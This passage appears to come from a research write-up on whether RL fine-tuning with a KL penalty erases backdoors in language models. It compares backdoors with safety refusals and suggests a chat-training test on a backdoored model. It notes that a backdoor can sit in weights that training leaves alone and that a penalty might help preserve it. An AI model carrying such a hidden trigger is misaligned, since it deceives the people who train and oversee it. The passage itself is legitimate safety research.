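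Chen and colleagues' two safety tests resemble a backdoor more than their other tests do, because refusing a harmful request is also a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, and Countdown puzzles contain no such requests. These tests make up two fifths of the average drop, which barely changed under GRPO in most cases. But harmful requests take many forms, so refusal probably relies on more widely shared features than the response to one fixed string does. Unlike an ordinary skill, a backdoor can also be placed deliberately in weights that ordinary training protects or leaves alone.

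The results from clean models suggest that a small β is unlikely to have a large effect on a backdoor when training rewards correct answers in mathematics or code. This is much less certain for chat training, because the Qwen3 models trained on chat without a penalty forgot a lot, and the KL terms in that study never covered the chat prompts. Chat training would therefore suit a matched test on a backdoored model, because the run at β = 0 would probably change the model enough that a penalty could help preserve the backdoor.
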